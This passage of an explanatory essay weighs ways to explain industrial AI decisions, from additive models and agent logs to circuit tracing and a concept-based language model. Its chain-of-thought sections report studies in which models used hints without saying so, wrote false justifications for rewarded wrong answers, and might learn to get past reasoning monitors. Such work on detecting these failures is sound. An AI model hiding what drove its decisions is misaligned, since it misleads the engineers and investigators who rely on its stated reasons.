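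An additive model is only as readable as its inputs. Most mechanics can follow a curve for temperature but not one for "wavelet coefficient 14". The plant can insist on inputs that its engineers understand, at some risk to accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step of a foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes from the training records. The modified model performed on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. It would let the plant see which old bearing failures an alarm was based on, but its earlier layers are still opaque, so nobody could tell why it treated those failures as similar.

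Readable models can also grow too large to understand. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. The model from Dimitriadis and colleagues has a curve for every input and a surface for every pair of inputs, so 20 sensors would mean 20 curves and 190 surfaces. A single decision may still be easy to follow if most of the terms are near zero, or if it takes only one path through a large tree. That is enough to investigate one alarm, but not to approve the whole model, as a safety assessor must.

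A more serious problem is that a readable model can rest on a coincidence. If all the recorded bearing failures happened in summer, the model's temperature curve will rise, and an engineer will find that reasonable because worn bearings do run hot. Rudin describes an X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" in the image, and is confident that an interpretable model would have exposed this. That is plausible for a cue as odd as a printed word, but a misleading cue that makes physical sense is much easier to miss. Because of the Rashomon effect, an equally accurate model might also have shown different curves.

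Curves can also have features that no data support. In the concrete model, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the curve for superplasticizer, an additive that makes wet concrete flow, bent strongly in a range where they had no samples. An engineer could mistake those bends for a property of concrete. The researchers plot the number of samples along with each curve, which makes the problem easy to spot.

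People may miss a model's errors even when they can see the whole model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices using a simple formula. Some participants saw how the formula worked, and others saw only its output. Those who saw a formula with few inputs were better at predicting its output for a new apartment, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and colleagues, mentions these experiments among work with "sometimes nonintuitive results".

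This is a good reason not to fill an operator's screen with curves, but it is weaker evidence about investigators, who already know that something went wrong and have time to work through the numbers. Being better able to predict the model's output may matter more to them.

### Relying on a track record instead

Some philosophers doubt that people need to understand a model. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments such as aspirin without knowing how they worked, and that tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is poorly defined, and that people can often achieve its purposes, such as justifying decisions or detecting discrimination, by other means. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports Watson and colleagues' related view that doctors must use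 whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

A plant could apply this view in its contract with the supplier, who would guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate and pay when the system exceeds it. Neither side would need to know what happened inside the network. The contract would settle who pays for the six idle hours, but it would not help the mechanic decide whether to replace a sensor or the supplier decide what to fix.

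For an inspection camera, a track record is often good enough. The plant can run thousands of parts with known defects past the camera in a few days, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the lamps or the product. If the camera detects the defects every time, a readable model would add little.

The pump alarm is much harder to validate. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of bearing failures, the plant would have to observe about 300 failures without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At three failures a year, that would take about a century. A supplier with thousands of pumps in service could collect the cases much sooner, but many would come from pumps with different loads and coolants.

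## Explanations written by language models

Readable models suit tables of sensor values, but much of the knowledge in a plant is in manuals, work orders and shift notes. Language models can use this text. Many now work as agents, calling other software, receiving the results and choosing their next step.

The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes maintenance agents that combine vibration, sound, infrared and log data, run diagnostic tools to find the cause of a failure, and recommend a repair. Other agents plan maintenance or answer technicians' questions from manuals and old work orders. At the chemical plant, such an agent could sort the night's alarms and decide which to pass on to the operator.

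Language models also write code for industry. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) presents CodeReAct, a system that analyzes work orders by writing and running programs. Its developers evaluated it on chillers. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an agent that helps program PLCs, the rugged computers that control many industrial machines, taking the particular plant into account.

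*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) uses agents in two roles. Offline, the agents write fixed production sequences, which saves programming effort. Online, each factory module has its own agent, which operates the live machine and responds to faults that programmers could not anticipate in a fixed program. The agents diagnosed faults without explicit rules for handling failures.

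### Why a written reason differs from an attribution

If an operator asks such an agent why it stopped the pump, it might answer that the vibration pattern suggests a worn outer ring. That looks more useful than a bar chart of Shapley values, which are calculated from the model's scores. But the agent's answer is another output of the model, which generates it one token at a time, just as it generated the decision to stop the pump. Nothing in this process forces the answer to match whatever led to the decision.

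Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. These steps can affect the answer because the model takes its own earlier text as input. An explanation written after the pump has stopped can't have affected the decision, though it may still be correct.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can leave out what changed the answer. When a prompt contained an answer attributed to an expert, models tended to adopt that answer without mentioning the expert in their reasoning. Most later tests follow the same procedure:

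1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

A plant could test its maintenance agent's explanations this way. Suppose the agent attributes a false alarm to a loose sensor. Staff then add a note to the work order saying that the supplier suggests a lack of grease as the cause. If the agent now attributes the alarm to a lack of grease, its explanation should mention the note.

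### What the hint tests found

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether two reasoning models mention hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a plant can't assume that a long explanation is complete.

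Anthropic then tried to raise the rate by training Claude on difficult math and coding problems. This helped at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

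Newer results vary more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Among the answers that a hint influenced, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. An operator who sees only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgments. Many providers of commercial models show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may also omit the acknowledgments.

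Measured faithfulness rates also depend on the classifier used. In a separate paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A supplier who advertises a faithfulness rate should therefore have to name the classifier as well as the model.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test, arguing that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A language model does many calculations in parallel, so any short text about them has to leave something out. In some models, more than half of the texts that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

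This is a fair objection to using the hint test as the only measure of faithfulness, but it is less helpful to an investigator. If the supplier's note changed the diagnosis from a loose sensor to a lack of grease, an explanation that lists five true facts about grease but not the note omits the one fact that matters for deciding who was at fault.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

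Anthropic pointed out that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. A model can copy a hinted letter without writing anything about it. Emmons and colleagues therefore tested Google's Gemini models with hints that took some work to use. Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026).

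One of the harder hints gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing X + D by 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted answer is C.

With simple hints, every model sometimes gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and did so more often than it would have chosen that answer by chance. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With harder hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint wrote out the arithmetic. The written reasoning was therefore more reliable when a model had to write out its reasoning to use the hint.

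This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. A hard question gives a model more reason to use a hint, but copying the hinted letter is still easy. In one example from Dhoot, Claude Opus 4.8 first concluded that the answer should be A, then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

Some models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them, so the results may not show how openly those models would have used hints they understood. A task that forces one model to write down its steps also may not force another to do so. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to, but Dhoot warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models to get past monitors.

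A misleading note in a work order is a simple hint to a maintenance agent, so the agent's written reasons are least dependable when a careless or self-interested remark could sway its decision. Its reasons are probably more dependable when the task requires a long calculation, such as estimating a bearing's remaining life from its load history.

An engineer can also test the reasoning by editing it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into chains of thought and checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others, and larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds instead that larger models follow their written steps more. If a plant runs its own model, an engineer can change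 "91 °C" to "61 °C" in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model still recommends stopping the pump because of overheating, the written temperature did not determine the recommendation.

### What an agent's log can prove

The software around the model can also log the tools an agent calls, the documents it retrieves and the commands it sends. This log doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. In Köhle and colleagues' design, agents operate each module through a server that passes their commands to the machine, and that server would be a good place to keep the log.

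Suppose an agent stops the cooling pump, and its log contains these entries:

| Time | Logged action | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:14:05 | The agent requests and receives the last 100 vibration readings | Which readings the agent had | Whether they affected its decision |
| 2:14:09 | The agent opens the 2023 edition of the pump manual | The agent used an outdated manual | Whether the current edition would have led to a different decision |
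| 2:14:20 | The agent sends the stop command | The agent stopped the pump, not the operator | Why it did so |

Reviewers can also use the log to refute a stated reason. If the agent writes that the greasing record shows 900 hours without service, but it never opened that record or got the figure from another source, the explanation is false or at best a lucky guess. This check requires a complete log, including everything in the agent's prompt.

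The plant can find out whether the old manual mattered by replaying the decision with the current edition. One run with each edition isn't enough, because language models on shared servers may answer the same request differently. If the agent stops the pump in 18 of 20 runs with the old manual and in 3 of 20 with the new one, the manual very probably made a difference.

Logs are more informative when the agent works in code. If CodeReAct counts last year's bearing failures, the program it wrote is the source of the number. An engineer can run the program again on the same work orders and might notice, for example, that it skipped every order with "bearing" misspelled. The engineer can't tell from the program why the model chose that search term, but can correct the count without knowing. Young describes a similar approach by Lyu and colleagues, which translates a question into a program before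 solving it, and notes that it doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can put into symbols.

### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

Many firms rent language models that run on a provider's computers. A plant that does this can log every prompt and answer, but it can't save the weights. If the provider updates the model under the same name, a re-run tests the new version. A different answer could then come from the update, from rounding or from a faulty log, and the plant may be unable to tell which. An identical answer shows only that the new version agrees with the old one in this case.

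If the provider withdraws the model, nobody outside the provider can re-run the decision. The plant can also no longer test explanations by removing a document, inserting a hint or editing the reasoning and re-running the model. A mechanic who sues two years after an accident may find that only the log remains.

The plant can reduce this risk through its contract, for instance by requiring a fixed version, notice before withdrawal, and an archived copy that an independent expert could run. With enough notice, it can rerun disputed decisions before the model becomes unavailable. It could also use an open-weight model and keep its own copy of the model and the software that runs it.

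The offline role that Köhle and colleagues describe avoids much of the problem. Once an agent has written a fixed production sequence, engineers can read, test and repeat it without the language model. If the provider later withdraws the model, the plant can still replicate every decision the program makes, although it can't repeat the process of writing the program.

### Looking inside a language model

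Logs and replays can show which document changed a decision, but not how the model used it. To learn how, researchers have to examine the network itself, which is difficult because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first one's internal state h from a small selection out of a large set of directions:

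h ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction, or "feature", and aᵢ is how strongly it is active. A typical training objective is to minimize

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One well-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the model computes with these features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders with different random starts produce different sets of features, and that randomized versions do as well as fully trained ones on some common tests. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which offers an alternative, but the findings they cite are a serious problem for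 anyone who wants to present such a feature as the reason for a decision.

Circuit tracing follows features through a language model's layers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces some parts of the model with more readable ones trained to imitate them. For a given prompt, the method draws a graph from the input words through the active features to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses such graphs to look for mismatches between a model's computation and its written reasoning.

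The graph describes the imitation, which only approximates the original. The graph also left out how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked on closing this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Anthropic made the method available for popular open-weight models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and said there that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. A plant that rents a closed model can't use these tools, because they require access to the model's internals.

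In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to perform a particular task. They found that circuits can explain correct answers much better than mistakes, which are what an investigator usually wants to explain. In one task, the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Anna".

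The researchers replaced all activity outside the circuit with average values, then checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model. Depending on how the circuit had been found, it agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model completed correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those the model got wrong. For most of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right answer, so an investigator who relied on it to explain those errors would be explaining decisions the model never made.

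The correct answers don't identify a single explanation either. One method's circuits had about 260 connections and another's had 6,498, yet both matched nearly all of those answers. The two sets of circuits were easier to tell apart on the errors.

Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the errors by adding missing pieces to a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. On new sentences, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The gap was smaller in some other tasks, partly because errors tend to be close decisions that small changes can reverse. A plant that receives a circuit as an explanation should therefore check whether the circuit reproduces the error under investigation.

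### A language model built to be inspected

Madsen and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by training a language model, Steerling-8B, with an explanation built in. Guide Labs first labeled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text and code with more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and styles. Just before the model chooses a word, a "concept module" rebuilds its internal state as a sum, so the score of any possible next word y is

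score(y) = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are directions that the model learned without labels, and there are three times as many of them as named ones. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one word. Their contributions sum exactly, as in an additive model.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Because the marker for a hidden word appears throughout training, feature attribution can use it as a baseline instead of an artificial one such as a black image. The system also retrieves training texts similar to its output, though the developers don't claim that those texts caused the output.

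They trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using amounts of computing power that differed by a factor of about a thousand. They found that the module's effect on performance was small and did not grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. The comparison with other models of similar size is more mixed:

| Model | Average score, base version | Average score, instruction-trained version |
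|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The columns use different sets of tests, so only scores within a column are comparable. The base version of Steerling-8B is 5.7 points below the average of the other five, and the instruction-trained version is 11.8 points below. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these gaps don't isolate the concept module's effect on scores. They also don't show that a model of this kind could match the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any in the table.

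The main training run took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors, or roughly 161,000 processor-hours, and the text also had to be labeled. Madsen and colleagues report that their schedule hid too many words, which caused the model to lose about a quarter of its best score on a general knowledge test before the run ended. The model also didn't respond reliably when they turned individual concepts up. Training on a further 150 billion tokens repaired much of the damage.

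The main measure of interpretability, "concept contribution", rose from 0.876 before instruction training to 0.893 after it. This measure counts both named and unnamed concepts. Suppose named concepts add 1 point to the score for the word "bearing", unnamed concepts add 2.5 and the remainder adds 0.5. The concept contribution is then 3.5/4, or 0.875, although named concepts account for only a quarter of the score. Instruction training also increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which makes their contributions harder to separate.

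Even if the concept "lubrication" accounts for most of a maintenance agent's diagnosis, the plant still doesn't know why that concept was active, because the layers that activated it remain opaque. The developers don't claim that people can understand the entire model. But if the plant has kept a copy of the model and the prompt, it could suppress the concept, run the model again and see whether the diagnosis changes.
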